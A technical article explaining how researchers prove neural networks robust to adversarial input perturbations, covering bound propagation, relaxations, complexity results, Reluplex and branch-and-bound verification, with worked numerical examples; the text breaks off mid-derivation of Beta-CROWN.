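# Formal verification of the robustness of neural representations to adversarial inputs

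## What it means to prove a neural network robust

Formally verifying a trained neural network's robustness means proving mathematically that it gives the right answer on every input in a specified set. The set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one percent in each pixel. A proof is needed because there are too many such images to test them all, and testing some of them doesn't show that the network is right on the rest.

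Interest in such proofs grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network labelled correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would alter the label. For every network and image they tried, they found such a change that people can hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

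Random noise seldom produces such points. One network that Szegedy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits made no errors when they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images, whose pixels range from 0 to 1. Deliberate changes averaging 0.058 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Researchers then proposed defences, but stronger attacks defeated many of them. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) noted that attackers had broken many of the defences proposed at one leading conference before the review period ended. They therefore sought guarantees that hold against any attacker, including one who knows the network completely.

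Tools for proving properties of neural networks already existed, but only for very small ones. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) mentions work from 2010 on networks with six nodes. In the same year that Ehlers's solver came out, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a solver and proved properties of networks with 300 hidden nodes each, which were prototypes for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Wong and Kolter, and at about the same time Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, instead trained networks so that a proof would be easier to find, an approach called certified defence.

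### Layers, representations and margins

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple function, the activation function, to every coordinate of the result. Most work on verification concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A ReLU neuron with a positive input passes it on unchanged, and one with a negative input puts out 0.

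The representation of an input x at a given layer is the vector h(x) of activations that x produces there. The rest of the network computes a function g of this vector, so the whole network computes g(h(x)). A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The predicted label is correct whenever the margin is positive.

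A network without activation functions would be easy to verify, because the margin between two classes would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that if each input coordinate can change by up to ε, the most this margin can fall is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. ReLUs make the margin piecewise linear, with many pieces, and its lowest point can lie on any of them. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general.

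### Which changes count

A claim of robustness is always relative to a perturbation set, the set of changed inputs that it covers. Two shapes dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ box lets every coordinate move by up to ε, independently of the others:

B∞(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

The ℓ2 ball limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change:

B₂(x, ε) = { x′ : √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε }

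The same ε defines regions of very different sizes under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. For a digit image of 784 pixels, the corners of the ℓ∞ box with ε = 0.1 lie at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the centre, so a proof for the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 covers only a small part of that box.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible sets: arbitrary changes to a few pixels, arbitrary changes inside one rectangular patch, and rotations or shifts in brightness. None of these sets captures exactly what people would call an unnoticeable change. Researchers use the box because it is a convenient stand-in. A proof does not cover any input outside the chosen set, however harmless the change may look. It also applies only to the surroundings of one input x, so each new image needs a separate proof.

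### Three properties

Let S be the perturbation set around x. Robustness, in the sense used from here on, is the statement

m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in S.

One can also make statements about the representation and leave the label out of it. A bounded shift means that the representation moves by at most some distance δ:

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x′ in S.

Confinement means that the activations stay inside a stated region R:

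h(x′) ∈ R for every x′ in S.

The region R could be a box, a polygon, or a set fitted to the training data's activations and then enlarged slightly.

On their own, a bounded shift and confinement imply nothing about the label, because the layers above could change their output sharply in response to a small movement. Once those layers are known, either property can be used to prove robustness. For confinement, suppose a proof about g alone shows that it gives a positive margin at every point of R. Then any input whose representation lies in R receives the correct label, so the network is robust on S if the representations of all inputs in S lie in R, regardless of how R was found.

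Several verification methods rely on this step. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) already propagated regions of activations from one hidden layer to the next. Das and colleagues study how to save computation by reusing such regions. The verifier proves once that a region at layer k is safe for the layers above, stores the region, and stops early on any later query whose activations at layer k fall inside it. They note that R must be large enough to contain everything the inputs in S can produce, but small enough for g to classify all of it alike. In their experiments, the number of queries that a few stored regions could settle varied widely between networks, because a region large enough to cover many queries is often too loose to be proved safe.

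For a bounded shift the argument needs one more quantity. Let K be the largest ratio between a change in the margin and the change in the representation that caused it, the Lipschitz constant of the margin as a function of h. If the representation moves by at most δ, the margin falls by at most Kδ, so

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Kδ,

and the network is robust whenever Kδ is smaller than m(x). Put differently, a bounded shift is confinement to a ball of radius δ around h(x), and the Lipschitz constant is a quick way of showing that the ball is safe.

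Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, build a classifier along these lines. A pretrained encoder turns the image into a representation, and a simple classifier labels it. A formula gives the distance r that the representation can move without changing the label. If the encoder stretches distances by a factor of at most L, inputs within r/L of the original keep its label. In the experiments, L is a statistical estimate. If the estimate is too low, the reported radius is too large, so those radii are not strictly proven.

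### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a perturbation set and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. It returns "proved", a counterexample or "unknown". These verdicts are easiest to compare using m*, the smallest margin over the perturbation set. The network is robust exactly when m* is positive.

Computing m* exactly usually takes too much computation, so verifiers bound it from below and above. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) sets the problem up this way, with the signs reversed. A positive lower bound proves the property, even though the exact value of m* remains unknown. An attack gives an upper bound by running the network on an actual input x′ in S, since m* can be no larger than the margin at x′. If that margin is zero or negative, x′ is a counterexample. If the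 lower bound is negative and every input tried has a positive margin, the verifier returns "unknown".

This is also why a failed attack doesn't prove a network robust. It shows only that m* is at most some positive number, so m* could still be negative. To create such cases for *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen points inside the perturbation set and to resist attack everywhere else. They then discarded every chosen point that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 counterexamples. Someone who judged these networks by the usual attacks would wrongly call them robust at some inputs.

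In their 2023 survey *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "maximal safe radius" for the largest distance ε that an input can move in any direction without changing its label. A proof of robustness at ε shows that this radius is at least ε, and an adversarial example at distance ε′ shows that it is at most ε′. Attacks and proofs can together narrow the range in which the radius lies, but each supplies only one of the two bounds.

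A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that always returned "proved" would be complete. Useful verifiers are sound. Those that are also complete are slow, while incomplete ones are faster but sometimes return "unknown" for a network that is robust. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because a complete verifier may need more time than is available. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, describe it as complete for ReLU networks given enough time, in the report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. But every question in that competition has a time limit, and even a complete verifier can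 run out of time before it reaches an answer.

Of the two, soundness matters more for safety, and the competition's scoring reflects this. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. There is no check as simple for a verdict of "proved", because it covers infinitely many inputs. Even a sound method can give wrong answers if its code has errors, and Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to find bugs in several leading verifiers.

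### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network is small enough to work through on paper, and later sections return to it. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. In the terms above, the original input is (0, 0) and the perturbation set is the ℓ∞ box with ε = 1. The first layer, which also opens a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

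and the ReLUs turn these into h₁ = max(z₁, 0) and h₂ = max(z₂, 0). The representation is the pair (h₁, h₂). The correct class has a constant score of 2.5 and its only rival has the score h₁ + h₂, so the margin is

m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

At the original input, both activations are 0 and the margin is 2.5. The network is robust if h₁ + h₂ stays below 2.5 over the whole box.

The margin never drops below 0.5, because h₁ + h₂ is at most 2. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only z₁ is positive, the sum is x₁ + x₂, and if only z₂ is positive, it is x₁ − x₂. Both are also at most 2. If neither is positive, the sum is 0. The sum reaches its maximum of 2 at (1, 1), for instance.

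The reachable activations fill the triangle where h₁ and h₂ are at least 0 and their sum is at most 2. The final layer gives every point in that triangle a margin of at least 0.5, so the network is robust.

Even the tightest bound on how far the representation shifts may not prove the network robust. The representation starts at (0, 0), and the farthest points it can reach are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the smallest correct bound in Euclidean distance is δ = 2. The disc of radius 2 around the origin also contains the point (√2, √2), where the margin is 2.5 − 2√2, or about −0.33. No input in the box produces that point, but the bound does not exclude it, so the proof fails. If the shift is measured by adding the absolute changes in h₁ and h₂, δ is again 2, but (√2, √2) is now too far away and the proof succeeds. A large shift also does not necessarily reduce the margin. Along the edge where x₁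 = 1, the representation moves from (0, 2) to (2, 0) while the margin stays at 0.5.

The proof by hand covered the four combinations of positive and negative z₁ and z₂. With 300 ReLUs there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to check one by one. The small network is robust because h₁ and h₂ can each reach 2 but never at the same time. To verify a larger network, a program would need to establish facts like this without trying every case.

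## Enclosing the activations layer by layer

Most verifiers avoid checking every combination of ReLUs by working with sets of activations. In bound propagation, the verifier starts from the perturbation set and computes, for each layer in turn, a region that contains all the activations the inputs can produce there. The exact reachable set is usually too complicated to store, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box. If the margin is positive everywhere in the last enclosure, the network is robust, and otherwise the verifier returns "unknown".

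The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose input z can be either negative or positive over the perturbation set. A stable ReLU is either the constant 0 or the identity, so it needs no approximation. For an unstable one, the verifier uses a relaxation, which is a simpler set that contains the graph of the ReLU.

### Intervals

A box gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the inputs v of an affine layer z = Wv + b satisfy l ≤ v ≤ u in every coordinate. Let W⁺ be W with zeros in place of its negative entries, and W⁻ be W with zeros in place of its positive ones. Then

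W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ z ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

because a positive weight contributes least at the lower end of its input's range and a negative weight contributes least at the upper end. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier only has to apply it to both ends:

if l ≤ z ≤ u, then max(l, 0) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ max(u, 0).

In the small network of the previous section, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. So h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and their sum is at most 4. The margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ is therefore at least −1.5, which doesn't prove that it stays positive. For the sum to reach 4, z₁ and z₂ would both have to equal 2. This is impossible, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1, but separate intervals for z₁ and z₂ cannot exclude the pair.

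### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves the dependence on shared inputs. It writes a vector of activations as a centre c plus multiples of fixed vectors g₁, …, gₖ:

v = c + e₁g₁ + … + eₖgₖ, where each eᵢ lies between −1 and 1.

An affine layer turns c into Wc + b and each gᵢ into Wgᵢ, with no loss of precision. If two neurons depend on the same eᵢ, its contributions can cancel when a later layer combines the neurons.

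An unstable ReLU does lose precision. As Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe it, the zonotope method encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. With λ = u/(u − l), these are

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l).

The verifier takes the line halfway between them and adds a new variable e for the remaining uncertainty. In the example, l = −2, u = 2 and λ = ½, so

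h₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½ + ½e₁ and h₂ = ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½ + ½e₂.

In the sum, x₂ cancels, leaving x₁ + 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above 2.5. The parallel lines also allow values that a ReLU never produces, since the lower line is at −1 when z = −2.

### Linear bounds, substituted backwards

The lower line does not have to be parallel to the upper one. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so

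αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method built on such pairs of lines. Another group developed DeepPoly, an equivalent analysis.

To bound the margin from below, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant.
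2. Replace each activation that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each one that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear function of the values z that enter the ReLUs, and it is never larger than the margin.
3. Substitute z = Wh + b, where h now stands for the activations one layer earlier. This step is exact.
4. Repeat until only the network's input x remains.

The result has the form m(x) ≥ A·x + d. Over an ℓ∞ box of radius ε around x₀, the minimum of the right-hand side is A·x₀ + d − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

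In the running example both activations have weight −1, so CROWN uses the upper line h ≤ ½z + 1 for each. Adding the two lines gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The margin is therefore at least −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so this proof fails too.

The remaining error comes from bounding the two ReLUs separately. Each upper line touches its ReLU only at z = −2 and z = 2 and is too high in between. The inputs can only produce pairs (z₁, z₂) in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. When z₁ = 2, z₂ must be 0, where its line is too high by 1. At the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and each line allows an activation of 1.5 where the true value is 1. Linear bounds preserve how z₁ and z₂ depend on the inputs, but they lose the constraint that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be close to their upper lines.

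CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On the larger ReLU networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, this rule increased the provable radius by 19 to 26 per cent over Fast-Lin, an earlier method with parallel lines. For networks with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN computed one radius in about a minute on a single processor core. It also bounds smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, using tangents and chords. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) derived the corresponding bounds for convolutions, pooling and skip connections, and its program ran up to 17 times as fast as Fast-Lin.

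### Bounds on hidden neurons are theorems too

To draw the lines for a neuron, the verifier needs its l and u. It obtains them by cutting the network off at that neuron and bounding the neuron as if it were the output. Before it reaches the margin, the verifier has therefore proved, for every hidden neuron j,

lⱼ ≤ zⱼ(x′) ≤ uⱼ for every x′ in S.

Together, these inequalities are a confinement theorem whose region R is a box. They also imply a bounded shift, since h(x) and h(x′) both lie in the corresponding box of activations. If lⱼ is positive, neuron j is active for every input in S. These results do not depend on the layers above, and they hold even when the proof about the label fails. In the running example, the verifier could not prove the margin positive, but it proved that h₁ and h₂ never exceed 2 and that their sum never exceeds 3.

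Loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers looser. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) has a worked example that shows this, using a network with two hidden layers and inputs −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. The first layer computes s₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂, then applies ReLU to get t₁ and t₂. The second computes q₁ = 4t₁ − 2t₂ and q₂ = 2t₁ + t₂, and the output is −2 ReLU(q₁) + ReLU(q₂).

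The exact minimum of the output is −33. Intervals give a lower bound of −56, and CROWN with every α at 0 gives −42. Much of CROWN's error comes from q₁, for which Marzari and colleagues used the interval bound q₁ ≤ 28. Reaching 28 requires t₁ = 7 and t₂ = 0 at the same time, but t₁ is 7 only at the input (2, 3), where t₂ is 6. The true maximum of q₁ is 22.

### Tuning the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced a method now known as α-CROWN, which optimises the lower slopes. It starts from CROWN's slopes and computes the bound. It then calculates how the bound changes with each slope, adjusts all the slopes slightly to tighten it, resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. For a lower bound, this is gradient ascent. Every slope in the range gives a true bound, so the program can stop after any step and the bound will still be sound.

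The maximum of q₁ shows how much a slope can matter. Since t₂ has a negative weight in q₁, its lower line enters the upper bound:

q₁ ≤ (7/3)(s₁ + 5) − 2αs₂.

CROWN's rule sets α = 1 because s₂ ranges from −10 to 18. The resulting bound is 38.7, which is worse than the interval bound. With α = 0, the bound is 28, and with the best slope, 7/24, it is 24.5.

In the running example, tuning changes nothing. Both activations have negative weights in the margin, so the lower lines never enter the calculation.

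Xu and colleagues compared their method with linear programming, which optimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities and was the usual way to get tight bounds. If the bounds on hidden neurons are held fixed, the best slopes give the same answer as the linear program. But α-CROWN can also tune the slopes used to compute the hidden bounds. In the two-layer example, the best slopes raise the lower bound on the output from −42 to −40.7 if q₁ ≤ 28 stays fixed, and to −36.75 if the verifier first tightens that bound to q₁ ≤ 24.5.

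*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in both the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions. Those tools use a Python library, auto_LiRPA. Luna implements the same method in C++, but it also keeps the tightest bound found so far for each hidden neuron. Without this change, an optimisation step can loosen the bound on a hidden neuron and make more neurons unstable, because the optimisation targets only the output bound.

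LeCates and Wu ran Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 competition, with 20 optimisation steps each. On ordinary processors, Luna's average output interval was narrower on five sets, equal on four and slightly wider on two. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 cases within five minutes, against 1,887 for auto_LiRPA. A case counted as finished if the program returned bounds, whether or not they settled the question. With a graphics processor, both programs finished every case, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast, partly because it starts up in 0.5 seconds instead of 4.8. The interval widths mostly differed by less than 3 per cent, so Luna's main advantage is speed. Like other leading tools, Luna does not account for rounding errors in its arithmetic.

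### Estimating hidden bounds from samples

Marzari and colleagues tighten the hidden bounds by sampling instead, so the bounds are no longer certain to hold. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on many random inputs from the perturbation set and records the smallest and largest value at each neuron. The samples can miss the extremes, so the recorded range may be narrower than the true range but never wider. In the two-layer example, the largest value of q₁ among 10,000 samples was 21.9, slightly below the true maximum of 22.

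To correct for this, they widen each range by a safety margin from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small observations. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the smallest and second-smallest values in the sample, the lower bound becomes

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where p is the accepted probability of error and a is a number estimated from the other extreme samples. The upper bound is similar. In a network with m neurons, all the ranges hold together with probability at least 1 − 2mp, and CROWN or α-CROWN then uses them in place of proved bounds. For q₁ the corrected maximum is 22.28, and the lower bound on the output improves from −42 to −34.9.

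A "robust" verdict from PT-LiRPA therefore holds only at a given confidence level, and that level depends on an assumption about how the values near the extremes are distributed. The correction can still underestimate the maximum, as it did when Marzari and colleagues applied it directly to the output of the same small network. It gave an estimate of 18.83, while the true maximum is about 18.9.

At a stated confidence of at least 99 per cent, PT-LiRPA's reported certified radius on ten images per network was 1.6 to 3.6 times that of CROWN, and at least 1.4 times that of newer methods including α-CROWN. Another experiment makes these figures harder to interpret. On a digit classifier with layers of 1,024 neurons, PT-LiRPA's bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once 1 − p exceeded about 0.995. By PT-LiRPA's own formula, 99 per cent confidence for a network of 2,000 neurons requires a p of about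 0.0000025, which makes 1 − p about 0.9999975.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Better slopes and better hidden bounds can only help up to a point. For a single ReLU with input between l and u, the smallest convex set that contains its graph is a triangle:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Every method described so far relaxes each ReLU to this triangle or to a larger set, except PT-LiRPA, whose sampled bounds can make the triangle smaller than a proof would allow. The other methods therefore cannot do better than a linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron and computes every hidden bound in the same way. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, where a convex set is one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. They also proved that the limit applies to a group of methods based on Lagrangian duality,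 which had seemed to avoid the relaxation by working with the exact network.

The running example is already at the barrier. The input (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 satisfies the constraints of both triangles, so no choice of lines can prove that the sum is below 3.

To measure how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the best possible linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with a fast method by Wong and Kolter, an exact solver limited to an hour per run, and a standard attack. The table gives their results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column shows the share of test images still classified correctly after the attack. The other columns show certified accuracy, the share classified correctly and proved robust.

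| How the network was trained | ε | Under attack | Exact solver | Best triangle relaxation | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 80% | 51% | 34% | 24% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 84% | 66% | 38% | 29% |
| To make proofs easier | 0.1 | 87% | 86% | 83% | 82% |

For the first two networks, the best relaxation proves about ten percentage points more than the fast one but still far less than the exact solver, even though the exact solver often ran out of time. The barrier makes little difference for the third network, which Salman and colleagues trained with Wong and Kolter's method, so how much the barrier matters depends on the network as much as on the verifier.

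### Relaxing several neurons together

One way past the barrier is to relax a neuron as a function of all its inputs, instead of only their weighted sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, a 2020 paper, does this and reports a fast algorithm that beats the best possible triangle relaxation. The idea solves the running example in two lines. Since x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ lies between −1 and 1,

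h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

The sum is therefore at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5, which is exact.

Another way is to relax several ReLUs jointly. Because ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|), the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2 implies

h₁ + h₂ ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

This inequality also proves the network robust. It constrains both neurons jointly, so it can't be derived from their separate triangles. Finding such inequalities takes more computation, and a wide layer has far too many groups of neurons to consider them all.

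Semidefinite programming, which also represents products of pairs of activations, gives tight bounds but is slow. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a linear relaxation first and used a semidefinite one only on the images that remained. This is sound because each image needs only one valid proof. On a digit classifier, it reduced the time from 156 to 72 minutes and raised the share of images proved robust from 22 to 36 per cent. The share rose partly because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge on images that the linear relaxation could verify.

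Joint relaxation cannot always find the exact bound, even with an ideal verifier that computes, for every layer, the smallest convex set containing all the values that can enter and leave it. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, and also proved that this verifier's error can be arbitrarily large.

Their example has two hidden activations, u₁ and u₂. The inputs can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the midpoint (1, 1). A convex set that contains the first two must also contain the midpoint. If the later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the value at the midpoint is 0, so the verifier cannot return a lower bound above 0. This problem does not arise in the running example because the triangle of reachable activations is already convex.

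Mao and colleagues extended the theorem to verifiers that treat any fixed number of layers together, and to sigmoid and tanh networks. They also found two ways to recover exact bounds. One is to rewrite the network with extra ReLU neurons that leave its function unchanged but carry more information forward. The other is to divide the input set into convex pieces and bound the network on each piece. Rewriting the network cannot work in general with single-neuron relaxations, because the triangle relaxation never gives exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

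## Splitting into cases until the proof is complete

A stable ReLU needs no relaxation, so a verifier can avoid losing precision at an unstable one by treating the inputs with z ≤ 0 separately from those with z ≥ 0. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the margin is a linear function of the input, and a linear program finds its exact minimum. However, each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ. Katz and colleagues found that this growth does occur in practice with solvers that simply go through the cases.

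### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness suggests that no algorithm can avoid this growth on all networks. It translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them at once. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. It computes the formula as follows:

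- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The output is the sum of the y values.

If there are n clauses and every input is 0 or 1, the output equals n exactly when all the clauses are true. So a program that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n could also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

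Fractional inputs complicate the argument, because if every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every y is 1, even if the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues therefore gave the network a further output for each input, max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c) with a small constant c, and required it to lie between 0 and c. But every x between 0 and 1 meets that requirement. Requiring the output to equal c would exclude fractions, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

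*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out flaws in the original proof and repairs them. One flaw is in the argument that a counterexample is always easy to check. Katz and colleagues proposed running the network on the counterexample, but did not show that some counterexample can be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead start from a list of which neurons are active and use a linear program to find the input.

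They argue that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Without this limit, it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Worst-case hardness doesn't determine how hard a particular network is to verify. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, is designed to split into cases as rarely as possible. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that combines logical case distinctions with arithmetic. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which assigns a value to every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex stores each ReLU's input z and output h as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate h = max(0, z).

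In one worked example, the network computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), and Reluplex checks whether the output can be at least 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1. The ReLU inputs are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, and h₁ is the first ReLU's output. All values start at 0. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, which requires h₁ = 0.5. This violates the first ReLU constraint because z₁ is still 0, so Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5, then sets x to 0.5 and z₂ to −0.5 to match. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting any ReLU into cases. In the Reluplex paper's experiments, the algorithm split a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

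A split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. On the aircraft networks, splitting about 10 per cent of the 300 ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others. Proving that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching took about eight hours and 52,080 splits in total, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states in a single network. Robustness proofs became much slower as the perturbation set grew. For one input, the proof took six seconds at ε = 0.01 and four hours at ε = 0.1.

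Mixed-integer programming hands the case distinctions to a general-purpose optimiser. In addition to ordinary variables, the program has a variable a for each unstable ReLU that must be 0 or 1. With l ≤ z ≤ u, an encoding that Sälzer and Lange describe amounts to

z = h − s, 0 ≤ h ≤ u·a, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, then s must be 0 and h equals z, so the neuron is active. If a = 0, then h must be 0 and z is at most 0. When a can take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe exactly the triangle relaxation of the previous section. The optimiser solves this relaxed problem first and then splits on a.

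The encoding works best with tight values of l and u. In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2 limit the relaxed h to 1 at z = 0, whereas −100 and 100 would allow it to reach 50. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple questions, with four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight and Gurobi answered three. But their encoding used one very large constant in place of l and u, so the comparison probably understates what mixed-integer programming can do. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the leading verifier α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, with tight bounds from α-CROWN.

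### The branch-and-bound loop

Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines splitting with the fast bounds of the previous section. The verifier splits only where the bound is too loose:

1. Start a list of open cases that contains only the original problem.
2. If the list is empty, return "proved". Otherwise, take a case from it.
3. Compute a lower bound on the margin for this case. If it is positive, the case is closed, so return to step 2.
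4. Search the case for a counterexample. If there is one, return it.
5. Choose an unstable neuron, add the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 to the list, and return to step 2.

If a case has no unstable neurons left, a linear program settles it. The method is sound because the two cases created by each split together cover the original case. It is complete for ReLU networks because the number of neurons is finite.

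In the running example, the network is robust if h₁ + h₂ stays below 2.5, and the best linear bound on the sum was 3. The verifier splits on z₁ = x₁ + x₂:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. The upper line for the other neuron gives h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which is at most 2, so this case is closed.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The sum is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which still reaches 3 at the input (1, 1).

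The verifier then splits the open case on z₂ = x₁ − x₂. If z₂ ≤ 0, the sum is x₁ + x₂, and if z₂ ≥ 0, it is 2x₁. Both are at most 2, so the property holds. The proof takes three cases instead of the four needed by hand. In a large network, closing a case early can avoid a very large number of further splits.

A verifier can also split the inputs, for example by cutting the range of x₁ in half. This works with any activation function and suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five each. It is impractical for images, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, as Kaulen and colleagues report.

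### Using the inequality that a split adds

Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input z makes the ReLU linear in each case and restricts the case to network inputs that give z the chosen sign. CROWN's backward substitution does not enforce this restriction, so it may take its minimum at an input outside the case. Linear programming can include the restriction, but is slow.

Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, included it by means of multipliers. Suppose that bound propagation has found m ≥ A·x + d in a case where z ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the product βz is at most 0 there, so

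m ≥ A·x + d + βz

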